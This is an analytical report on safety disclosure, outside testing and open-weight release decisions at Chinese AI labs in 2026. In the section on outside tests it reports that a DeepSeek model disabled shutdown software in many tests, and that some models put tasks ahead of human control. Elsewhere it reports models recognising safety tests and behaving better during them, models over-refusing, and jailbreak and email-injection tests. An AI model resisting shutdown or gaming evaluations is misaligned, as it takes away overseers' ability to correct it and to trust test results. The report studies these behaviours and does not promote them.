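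ByteDance had reportedly formed a different department for "AI data and safety" two months earlier, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Despite the name, its reported work is mostly finding, generating and cleaning training data, which has little to do with frontier safety.

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, promised the most money. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, he announced a two-year "Touch High" plan to pursue AGI instead of short-term sales. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* translates the last of the plan's four priorities as "ultimate security governance". Tang wrote that safety constraints must become firmer as models become more capable. The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reports that he plans to put resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, into mechanistic interpretability,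 the study of a model's internal workings.

Ten billion yuan would be more than four times Zhipu's total research and development spending in 2024, and over a third of the US$4 billion it had set out to raise from investors three days before the letter. Tang gave no timetable in the published extracts, and "resources" could include computing power that also serves other research. Investors could check the promise if Zhipu reported its interpretability spending separately.

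Interpretability might help a lab notice that a model was concealing its abilities. It wouldn't by itself stop a user from building a weapon, and one of the index's reviewers objected to relying on it because "detection is not prevention." Tang also proposes in the letter to let a model rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that it can improve faster than human engineers allow. TC260 lists that kind of self-improvement among the dangers in its Framework. Zhipu would therefore increase one of the risks that its safety research is supposed to control.

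Tang's view of safety also suits an open-weight lab. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports his argument that security comes from openness, not barriers. At the time, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models, which would have hurt Zhipu's business.

Other founders have said less about safety. The day before Tang's letter, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, wrote to his staff. He promised to take no salary until the company achieves AGI, to give long-serving staff 4 percent of its shares from his own holding over four years, and to use another 1 percent to support open-source developers. National Business Daily's account of the letter mentions no safety measures. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and the founders of Moonshot are not known to have made a safety pledge comparable to Tang's.

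StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo is a partial exception. In July 2025 he signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement in which Chinese and foreign scientists warn that advanced AI may deceive people and escape their control. It calls on frontier developers to provide safety assurances and on the world to agree on verifiable red lines. Zhu's signature is evidence of his own views, but it doesn't commit StepFun to run any tests.

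A lab whose founder is silent on safety may still do safety work, but that work is easier to cut because staff who want to delay a launch can't quote their boss in support. Founders control most of these labs, so a clear public statement from one of them could matter more to employees than a pledge that the lab's policy staff signed.

### The grades and what they measure

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in summer 2026, three of them Chinese. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from public documents, outside tests, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies against fixed standards in the areas they knew best, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

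| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Anthropic, the highest overall | C+ (2.66) | B− | B |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| Mistral, the lowest overall | F (0.33) | F | F |

Zhipu and DeepSeek both received a D in the previous edition, in winter 2025. Chinese labs had not published frameworks, so they could earn only a little credit in that area, for signing commitments and, for Zhipu and Alibaba, having safety teams. Signing can therefore bring a lab a small benefit abroad even if it changes nothing else. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference."

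The governance grades cover whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit and whether staff can safely report problems. None of the three Chinese companies had published a whistleblower policy. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade a company with no policy and no known case of retaliation, and some found little to evaluate at Zhipu and DeepSeek. Alibaba Cloud received the highest governance grade of the three, even though reviewers had a documented case of retaliation there against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

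The main objection to the index is that it rewards publication. A Chinese lab that reported careful tests only to the CAC or CAICT, neither of which publishes the details, could still fail. The institute accepts much of this. It says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice, and it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation to reduce the bias.

Some results suggest that publishing a framework does little by itself to raise a company's grade. xAI has published one and received a D for it, one step above Zhipu and Alibaba, which have none. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, but it scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba. American and European companies also failed, and one of the seven reviewers, Zeng Yi, works in Beijing, so unfamiliarity with China can't fully explain the low Chinese grades.

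It also makes sense to reward labs for publishing their safety frameworks, because a lab can change a private threshold just before a launch without anyone outside noticing. The objection to rewarding publication is stronger for testing, where a lab may have done excellent work that it can't publish without helping attackers. CAICT could settle part of the question by letting independent reviewers read what the signatories sent it in 2025.

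## The safety results labs publish and what outside tests find

Outsiders need published results to check whether a lab that pledged to test its models did so. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked for such results across 857 models that the nine leading Chinese labs released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 models, or 3.6 percent, had a lab-published safety-evaluation result that the researchers could match to that specific model, according to a Reuters report that China Economic Review summarises. The result was available at or before launch for nine of these, or 1.1 percent of all releases. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

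The other 13 releases presumably came with some statement about safety but no result that matched the model. The definition doesn't require a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a lab could qualify with a score for how often its model refuses illegal requests. The number of releases with a frontier safety result may therefore be well below 31.

### Start-ups and large firms

SemiAnalysis also compared the five start-ups with the four large groups.

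| | Releases | With a published result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Large firms | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| All nine labs | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The start-ups published results about three times as often, although Alibaba and Tencent can far more easily afford the work. Part of the gap may arise because SemiAnalysis counted each version of a model separately, including different sizes and versions for coding or images, even if nobody would expect a separate test of each one. If the large firms' releases belonged to 135 model families and the start-ups' to 158, and every published result covered a different family, the rates would be about 8 and 13 percent. That gap is narrower, but labs would still have published no results for almost nine in ten families.

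The average also covers 2021 and 2022, when few developers anywhere published safety tests of their language models, so 3.6 percent probably understates what the labs do now.

This method misses unpublished tests. Every lab with a filed chatbot has tested it for forbidden content, and some may also have run dangerous-capability evaluations without publishing them. Once a test is finished, publishing a good result has almost no downside for the lab, but a bad result can drive away customers and draw the attention of officials. The published results are therefore probably better than the unpublished ones.

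For 22 of the 31 releases, the results came out after launch. This fits the rule about private benefit, since publishing later doesn't delay the release. The labs may still have finished testing before launch and written up the results afterwards. But a company choosing a model in the first weeks after its release has no results to consult, and if the weights are open, the lab can't recall downloaded copies after a bad result.

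### DeepSeek's record from V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek has published far more about how it builds models than about how it tests their safety. Its December 2024 technical report on V3 described the model's design, training and cost in detail but had no section on safety tests.

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, published in January 2025, discussed safety mainly as a reason for a lower test score. After a final round of training to make it more helpful and less harmful, R1 refused some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge and scored 63.7 percent. DeepSeek wrote that the model could have scored above 70 percent without the safety training. The paper gave no results for how safe the training had made the model.

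Those results came almost eight months later, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, on 17 September 2025. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek compared R1 with other models on public safety benchmarks and tested it in many languages and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek rated the model's safety without a separate risk-control system as moderate, similar to that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adding such a system improved the results considerably. DeepSeek can run one on its own service, but people who download the weights have to set one up themselves.

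DeepSeek added details about safety because peer reviewers had asked for more information. *Nature* could refuse to publish the paper, so the reviewers had a little of the power that the CAC has over a launch. DeepSeek also wanted the prestige of publication, and the extra work didn't delay any product. But the lab had already released newer models by then, so the results were of limited use to anyone choosing a current one.

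Outsiders have produced much of the public evidence on the safety of DeepSeek's V4 family, released in 2026. *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in the second week of September and that it narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding and agent tasks. DeepSeek released an updated version, V4.1 Flash-1017, on 17 October, and within days a Chinese safety group had tested how it behaved as an agent.

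DeepSeek's record may reflect how little it gains from publishing safety results. Developers who read its technical reports can reuse a method that saves memory, and they reward the lab with attention and job applications, but few of them can use a biological risk score. Commercial secrecy doesn't easily explain the record, because DeepSeek has given away weights and engineering methods that other labs would protect.

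### What Chinese testers found

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most detailed early results from a Chinese institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers the seven dangers in the laboratory's framework and reports that no tested model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research without human control. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. In February 2026 it released an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which also proposes ways to reduce the risks.

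Concordia AI repeats its tests regularly, so it can measure trends. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with a report for the third quarter of 2025, covering 15 leading developers worldwide. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* scores the strength of models' safeguards out of 100. Only 40 percent of models scored above 80, and 20 percent scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families, from the American labs Anthropic and OpenAI, stayed above 80 in every test. On an honesty test, four models scored above 80 and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

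Concordia AI reported in May that, by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of its platform on 19 July, and in an August update it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

These findings are compatible, because risk depends on a model's abilities as well as its safeguards. Take an invented index that multiplies a model's ability by the weakness of its safeguards, both on a scale of 0 to 100. If ability rises from 20 to 80 while the safeguards improve from 70 to 80, the index goes from

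20 × (100 − 70) = 600 to 80 × (100 − 80) = 1,600.

The risk has nearly tripled even though the safeguards are better. Some of the rise could come from new tests in the second version of the platform. Because the monitor covers developers in several countries, its overall trend isn't evidence about Chinese policy in particular.

Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek's October model, V4.1 Flash-1017, were unusual because a Chinese group named a Chinese lab and published its model's failures. CAICT has mostly not named the models in its results. Fangcun, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of whether the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that it did better than earlier V4 models in several areas, including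 scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. It still sometimes put finishing a task ahead of human control. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, it disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

The difference between those two figures shows that a company building an agent on this model can remove most of the problem with one clear instruction, if it knows that it needs to. DeepSeek could have alerted its customers by publishing a result at launch. Fangcun found that in the week after its release, the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many labs' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there before anyone outside Fangcun saw the test results.

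Fangcun received no money, free computing power or private access from DeepSeek, and used the same API as any customer. This protected its independence but limited the tests. The researchers couldn't examine a version that hadn't been trained to refuse requests unless they modified the weights themselves, and they couldn't test any model before its public release. They ran the tests between 4 and 25 October, so at least the first 13 days must have involved earlier models or preparation.

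### What the US government's tester found

CAISI, the American government's evaluator, tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in more depth. It downloaded the open weights and ran them on its own servers with Zhipu's recommended settings. It first reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

| Test (percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
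|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hard security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 matched the American models on the science questions but was well behind on cyber and programming tasks. To combine many such tests, CAISI gave each model a level of ability, θ, and each task a level of difficulty, δ. It then chose the values that best fitted the results, assuming that a model succeeds with probability

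1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI's charts show ability in points, and a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points stronger would therefore solve the same task about 91 percent of the time.

On this scale, GLM-5.2 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. That put it about six months behind the American frontier overall and four months behind in cyber. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a second outside test, in which the model did better on limited technical tasks than on longer attack scenarios or open-ended research into real targets.

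GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a user presented a request. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all with an obviously malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that asked for a working exploit without stating a malicious purpose. Security staff do similar work legitimately, so refusing all such tasks would hinder them. In biology, the model answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but more often and in more detail than the American ones.

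CAISI's biology test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence about the model's safeguards, but not about how much it could help someone make a weapon.

The comparison of safeguards is also uneven, because CAISI tested the American models with the additional filters that their developers run on their services, but tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without any. Zhipu's own service may refuse more requests than the model did in these tests. Testing an open model without filters is still reasonable, because anyone who runs the weights privately can leave Zhipu's filters out. They can also remove the model's trained refusals. CAISI didn't try this, so its results probably understate how easily someone could misuse the model.

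CAISI's comparisons need careful reading because it belongs to a government that wants to slow Chinese AI. But it published its methods at length and reported some results that favoured Zhipu. None of the publicly known attacks it tried, such as hiding instructions in an email, hijacked GLM-5.2 when the model was working as an agent. The model also withstood more rounds of custom-made attacks than other open models, though fewer than the American closed ones.

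Zhipu said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private programming test that could not have leaked into the training data, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Zhipu's published scores were accurate where CAISI checked them, so the difference probably comes from which tests Zhipu chose to report. A lab could be selective about its safety results in the same way, so outside tests would still be useful even if every lab published some.

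Timing limits what outside tests can achieve. NIST, the agency that CAISI belongs to, released the assessment on 17 July, 31 days after Zhipu released the weights (NIST, 2026). By then NIST could warn users but couldn't influence Zhipu's decision to release the weights.

Zhipu published scores for its next model, GLM-5.3, on two cyber benchmarks and had outside security partners evaluate it before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. One of the benchmarks was the browser test that CAISI had used. China's filing rules didn't require Zhipu to publish these scores. CAISI's assessment may have prompted the lab to disclose more, but the new model was also stronger, which gave Zhipu better reason to be careful.

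### Models that recognise a test

All these results are less reliable if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro could recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that this ability had been close to zero in Chinese models a few months earlier and had risen to near the level of American models. V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Fangcun gave a similar warning about DeepSeek's October model.

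A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those, then

real failure rate = measured failure rate / (1 − r).

If a model misbehaves in 2 percent of tests, but recognises half of them and behaves well in those, its real rate of misbehaviour is 4 percent. If it recognises 90 percent of them, the real rate is 20 percent. The real rate could also be lower than the measured one, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things that it would not do in earnest. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. Testers would need to compare the results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, which only the lab and the companies that run the model have.

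### Why Chinese labs differ from one another

National policy is nearly the same for all nine labs, but outside tests show large differences between their models. Holistic AI, a company that assesses AI systems, measured how often models resisted jailbreaks, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*.

| Model | Lab | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | MiniMax | 100% |
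| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct | Alibaba | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 42% |
| QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 32% |

Claude scored 100 percent and GPT-4.5 scored 97, so the best Chinese model in this group matched the best American one. The two Alibaba models were 52 points apart, although they have the same owner, home city and regulator. A lab's choices about how to train each model can therefore matter as much as differences between companies. These are older models, and labs have since changed their practices. Moonshot, for example, has removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

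A model may score high partly because it refuses too much. MiniMax's later M2.5 relied heavily on refusals in tests based on Chinese risk categories. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests, so a lab couldn't do well on it by training a model to refuse everything sensitive. The index combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common tricks. It doesn't measure the dangerous abilities a model may have behind its refusals.

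Labs also differ in how much they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with building some safety research into its products. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 also had stronger safeguards than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. Zhipu thus seems to be more open and to have better safeguards than some of its rivals, but one lab is far too little evidence that more open labs generally have better safeguards.

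These differences show that a Chinese lab has room to do better under the present rules, but they don't rule out an effect of policy. A policy that affects every lab equally could lower all their standards without creating any difference between them. Detecting that effect requires comparing Chinese labs with similar companies elsewhere.

### Weak disclosers abroad

The American company xAI and the French company Mistral do not depend on Chinese officials, yet they received the same failing grade as DeepSeek in the Future of Life Institute's summer index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek all ignored the institute's survey. Labs can evidently disclose very little even when Chinese industrial policy is not the reason.

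Few labs anywhere publish comparable safety results. *The US-China AI gap closed. The responsible AI gap didn't* (2026) reports that, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, developers of leading models consistently published scores on common capability benchmarks, but most published nothing on common tests of security or fairness. Only one model in Stanford's comparison, GPT-5.2, had a published score on StrongREJECT, a standard test of resistance to jailbreaks. Stanford's measure is stricter than the one SemiAnalysis used, because many labs publish results from other kinds of tests. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese labs, so its 3.6 percent figure alone can't show how far they trail labs elsewhere.

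The difference is clearest among the leading labs. Several American labs regularly publish dangerous-capability results with a new model, and no Chinese lab does so as consistently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began publishing these results before any American law required it, so the lack of a Chinese law can't fully explain the difference. Those labs had employees, customers and critics who asked for results. Chinese labs depend more on officials, who ask mainly about content before a launch.

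Chinese rules have also improved some practices. In its winter 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute said reviewers praised safety measures that Chinese labs take because of domestic regulation, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Labs have generally had to meet the state's specific requirements. This supports the view that the low rate of frontier disclosure is due more to gaps in those requirements than to a general unwillingness to comply.

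### Explanations other than policy

A lab that trails the frontier has less reason to test for new dangers. If a more capable American model has been on the market for six months without causing a disaster, a Chinese lab can argue that its own will be no worse. This could also explain Mistral's record. But the argument fails when the American model is closed and the Chinese one is open, because only the American developer can block a suspicious customer. It also weakens as the gap narrows. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber, and Zhipu published cyber scores for its next, stronger model. If trailing the frontier is the main reason labs publish few safety results, other labs should publish more as their models catch up.

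Small teams are a less convincing explanation for the lack of published safety results. A start-up may have nobody who can judge a biological test, but Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance can hire such people, and the large firms still published results for only 2 percent of their releases. They may struggle to keep up with the number of models they release, but that would reflect their priorities more than a lack of money. Staff shortages could still limit the quality of what the start-ups publish.

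ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* reports that nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 had open weights, and that engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example. This openness seems to explain who tests the models better than it explains why labs publish so few safety results. Outsiders can test a model that anyone can download, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and labs that expect this could publish less themselves. But the start-ups, which are generally more open than the large firms, also published results more often. ByteDance has even more need to publish its own results, because it keeps its main models closed and outsiders can test them only through its service.

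The chip shortage explains even less of the disclosure record. Running a pre-release evaluation takes few chips, and publishing the results takes none. Large firms have more chips than start-ups but publish less often. xAI has some of the world's largest computing clusters and received a failing grade. Graylin and colleagues report the complaint that American restrictions undermine safety, but that complaint is stronger for monitoring and safety research than for disclosure.

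The DeepSeek researcher quoted by Zhang described race pressure, which also affects American labs. Chinese industrial policy may add to this pressure by bringing in more competitors and rewarding early launches, but didn't create it.

Labs' beliefs about the technology may matter too. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. People who expect a very capable tool will worry about misuse and faulty agents but see less need to test whether a model might escape human control. The same essay notes, however, that Zhipu wants its next model to fully train itself, so at least one lab is planning for rapid self-improvement.

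Policy can also influence what people at the labs believe. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, but it doesn't call for slower development. If labs start publishing loss-of-control tests in 2027 without a new rule, possible reasons will include official language, stronger models, and customers who want to know whether their agents will stop when told to.

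## Open weights, staged releases and export controls

Anyone who can download a model can test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but can also strip out its safeguards. Most of the leading Chinese start-ups accept this risk and make their strongest models free to download. In 2026 Zhipu and Moonshot took some precautions before doing so, and Beijing proposed export controls that cover large models.

### What a lab gains by giving a model away

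A lab that publishes its weights loses some sales because other companies can host the model and charge less, but a start-up with few paying customers at home has few sales to lose. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites an interview with Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu. Zhipu's flagship model was closed in 2024, but the lab's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek released R1. They saw that a free model could make a lab famous, and that fame could bring in paid work through the API and partnerships.

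Li also said that Zhipu could reach American customers only by being open, since "people just don't accept your API." A company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to China or rely on a Chinese supplier to keep the service running.

Open release also helps a lab that is short of chips. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that such a lab struggles to serve its users while it trains the next model. If the weights are public, other companies can serve some of those users on their own chips. Webster adds that start-ups saw how much attention DeepSeek got, and that such attention helps them attract investors and staff. Chinese chipmakers also benefit, because they can adapt their products to open-weight models.

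Cheung and Wang report that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in 2025, and that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen.

The government has its own reasons to like open weights. Ministries, banks and the military can run an open model offline, on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. Free models also build goodwill in developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. A lab can therefore gain official favour as well as users by publishing its weights.

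### A release nobody can undo

If someone misuses a closed model, the lab can block the account, add a filter or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. A safer version replaces the old one only if users choose to switch. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the concern that neither developers nor regulators can trace open weights after people modify them and pass them on.

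A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little. The engineer argued that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States has enough but already has stronger models. This is a fair argument about rival states, but a criminal group needs much less computing power. An eight-chip server that can run Kimi K3 costs about $12,000 a week at the rental price given by CTB with Zhou Zhou.

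A lab's decision to publish can be written as a second rule. It publishes the weights when

G > R + s·H

G is what the lab gains in users, recruits, standing and later sales. R is the revenue it loses to other companies that host the model. H is the expected harm from misuse, and s is the share of that harm the lab bears through lawsuits, sanctions or a damaged reputation.

Suppose a lab expects to gain 60 million yuan from publishing a model's weights but lose 20 million in sales. There is a 1 percent chance that someone will use the model to cause 10 billion yuan of damage, so the expected harm, H, is 100 million yuan. If the lab bears 5 percent of that harm, its total expected loss is 20 + 5 = 25 million yuan, which is less than its gain, so it publishes.

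That decision may still be good for the world, because other people also gain from a free model. If they gain 200 million yuan, the net benefit is 60 − 20 + 200 − 100 = 140 million. If they gain only 30 million, there is a net loss of 30 million. The lab publishes in both cases, because it doesn't receive the benefit to others or bear most of the harm. Its gain also comes within days, while the harm may come years later.

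Open weights also make a safety test before release much more valuable to the public. Suppose a test has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause 1 million yuan of harm a day. If the model is closed and the lab would otherwise notice and fix the flaw after 30 days, finding it early prevents 30 million yuan of harm. If the model is open and people would otherwise use the flawed version for two years, finding it early prevents 730 million. The test's expected value to the public is therefore 1.5 million yuan for the closed model and 36.5 million for the open one. But a lab that bears 5 percent of the harm gains less than 2 million yuan from the test even when the model is open. In the earlier hypothetical, the ten-day test cost the lab 14 million yuan more than it saved, so a gain of this size wouldn't change the lab's decision.

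### What Zhipu and Moonshot held back

A lab can lose less by being cautious if it launches its own service first and publishes the weights later. Zhipu staged the release of GLM-5.3, holding back the weights until outside security partners had evaluated the model. Zhipu published scores on two cyber benchmarks at the same time, so it probably held the weights back because the model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor.

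Moonshot also releases its models in stages. According to Cheung and Wang, it launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. The gaps of 11 and 12 days may have had nothing to do with safety, because they also let Moonshot sell access without competition from other hosts. But either gap would have been long enough for the ten-day test.

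Staging changes the result in the earlier hypothetical. The test cost 4 million yuan, and each day of delay cost another 3 million because it held up the whole launch. If the service launches on time and only the weights wait, the lab loses only the benefit of having the weights out sooner. Suppose that is worth 0.8 million yuan a day. The test then costs

4 + 10 × 0.8 = 12 million yuan,

which is less than the 20 million it brings in. The lab runs it without any new law or subsidy. Staging works for this lab as long as a day's delay of the weights costs less than 1.6 million yuan.

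While a model is available only as a service, the lab can also monitor real use and catch rare dangerous answers that a small test would miss. But attackers who know the weights will be released can avoid this monitoring by waiting for them.

The main weakness of a staged release is that the lab can publish the weights whatever the test finds. Zhipu had no published safety framework in June, so outsiders could not know what result would have made it keep GLM-5.3 closed. The evaluation could still have led Zhipu to fix problems, even if it was always going to publish the weights.

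Moonshot also removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made.

How much protection this gives depends on the kind of attack. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an attack needs five steps and that the model's chance of completing each one equals its test score. The removal then lowers the chance of completing all five from 61 percent to 35 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for the previous model. But if the attacker can try each step three times, the chance of completing a step is over 99 percent with or without the removal, so most of the protection disappears.

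Removing training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a jailbreak can't bring out knowledge the model never learned. Removing data is less effective for hacking than it might be for biological weapons, since a good programmer can work out a lot about attacks from ordinary code. That may be why the score stayed so high. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material for a small fraction of the original training cost.

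The gap between 90.5 and 81 percent suggests that Moonshot has, or once had, a version trained on the attack material. If so, the lab's own security matters, because someone could steal that more dangerous version.

### Why they might have been careful

Zhipu and Moonshot could have had several reasons for these precautions, and the public evidence doesn't settle which mattered most.

Conscience explains Moonshot's decision to lower its hacking score fairly well. A high score is good publicity, especially for a lab that wins customers through benchmarks, and no Chinese rule required the reduction. Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. It also published the higher score, so outsiders can see that the reduction was modest.

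Signals from Beijing may also have influenced Moonshot's choice of training data. On 16 October, a week before Moonshot launched the model, the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. The announcement probably came too late to affect the choice, since labs normally choose training data well before a launch. But officials had been preparing the draft since the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies, so Moonshot may have known what was coming. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that in July, according to Reuters, the authorities had discussed limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Zhipu therefore had a clear reason to show that it could release a strong model responsibly.

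Fear of American sanctions would affect Moonshot more than most labs, because it trains partly on computing power abroad. It expected its releases to slow greatly if it lost access to that computing power. An open model that became known for helping hackers would give American officials another reason to cut Moonshot off. But American measures so far have mostly targeted chips and distillation, and a hacking score of 81 instead of 90.5 percent probably would not change any official's mind.

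Customer demand seems to explain Zhipu's behaviour better than Moonshot's. A company that wants a model to find flaws in its own software will look for high cybersecurity scores, and an outside evaluation reassures it that the seller has thought about misuse. Zhipu could therefore advertise both the model's ability and the company's caution. Moonshot's customers may have lost some help with defence, since defenders use much of the same knowledge as attackers.

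A lab that removes dangerous material out of conscience should keep doing so even when a rival's unfiltered model scores higher, while a lab that does it for customers should drop measures that buyers don't notice. Moonshot hasn't faced a hard test of its motives yet, because Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index on 3 December, according to Raschka.

### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

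In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and said the model rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Safety is probably not the main reason Alibaba withheld the weights, although this looks like the most cautious choice of the three.

Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max and sold access through its API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an internal dispute in January 2026, when the technical team wanted to release weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. In the rule for publishing, R is high because Alibaba has a large cloud business, and G is lower than for a start-up because Alibaba is already famous and can pay for talent. Alibaba would therefore keep its best model closed even if H were zero.

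Keeping Qwen4-Max closed makes it safer in some ways, whatever the motive, because Alibaba can still fix or withdraw it. But outsiders can test it only through Alibaba's service, and large Chinese firms rarely publish safety results, so the public may know less about its dangers than about those of an open model.

Alibaba could also change its mind if the market changed. A lab that keeps its weights private for commercial reasons may publish them when the model is no longer worth selling, even though any dangerous abilities the model has will remain.

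### What the draft export controls cover

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three are AI technologies, in the categories of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biotechnology and solar power.

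China has used this catalogue since 2001, mainly to protect technologies that matter to its economy and security. In July 2025, for example, it added some battery manufacturing technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them.

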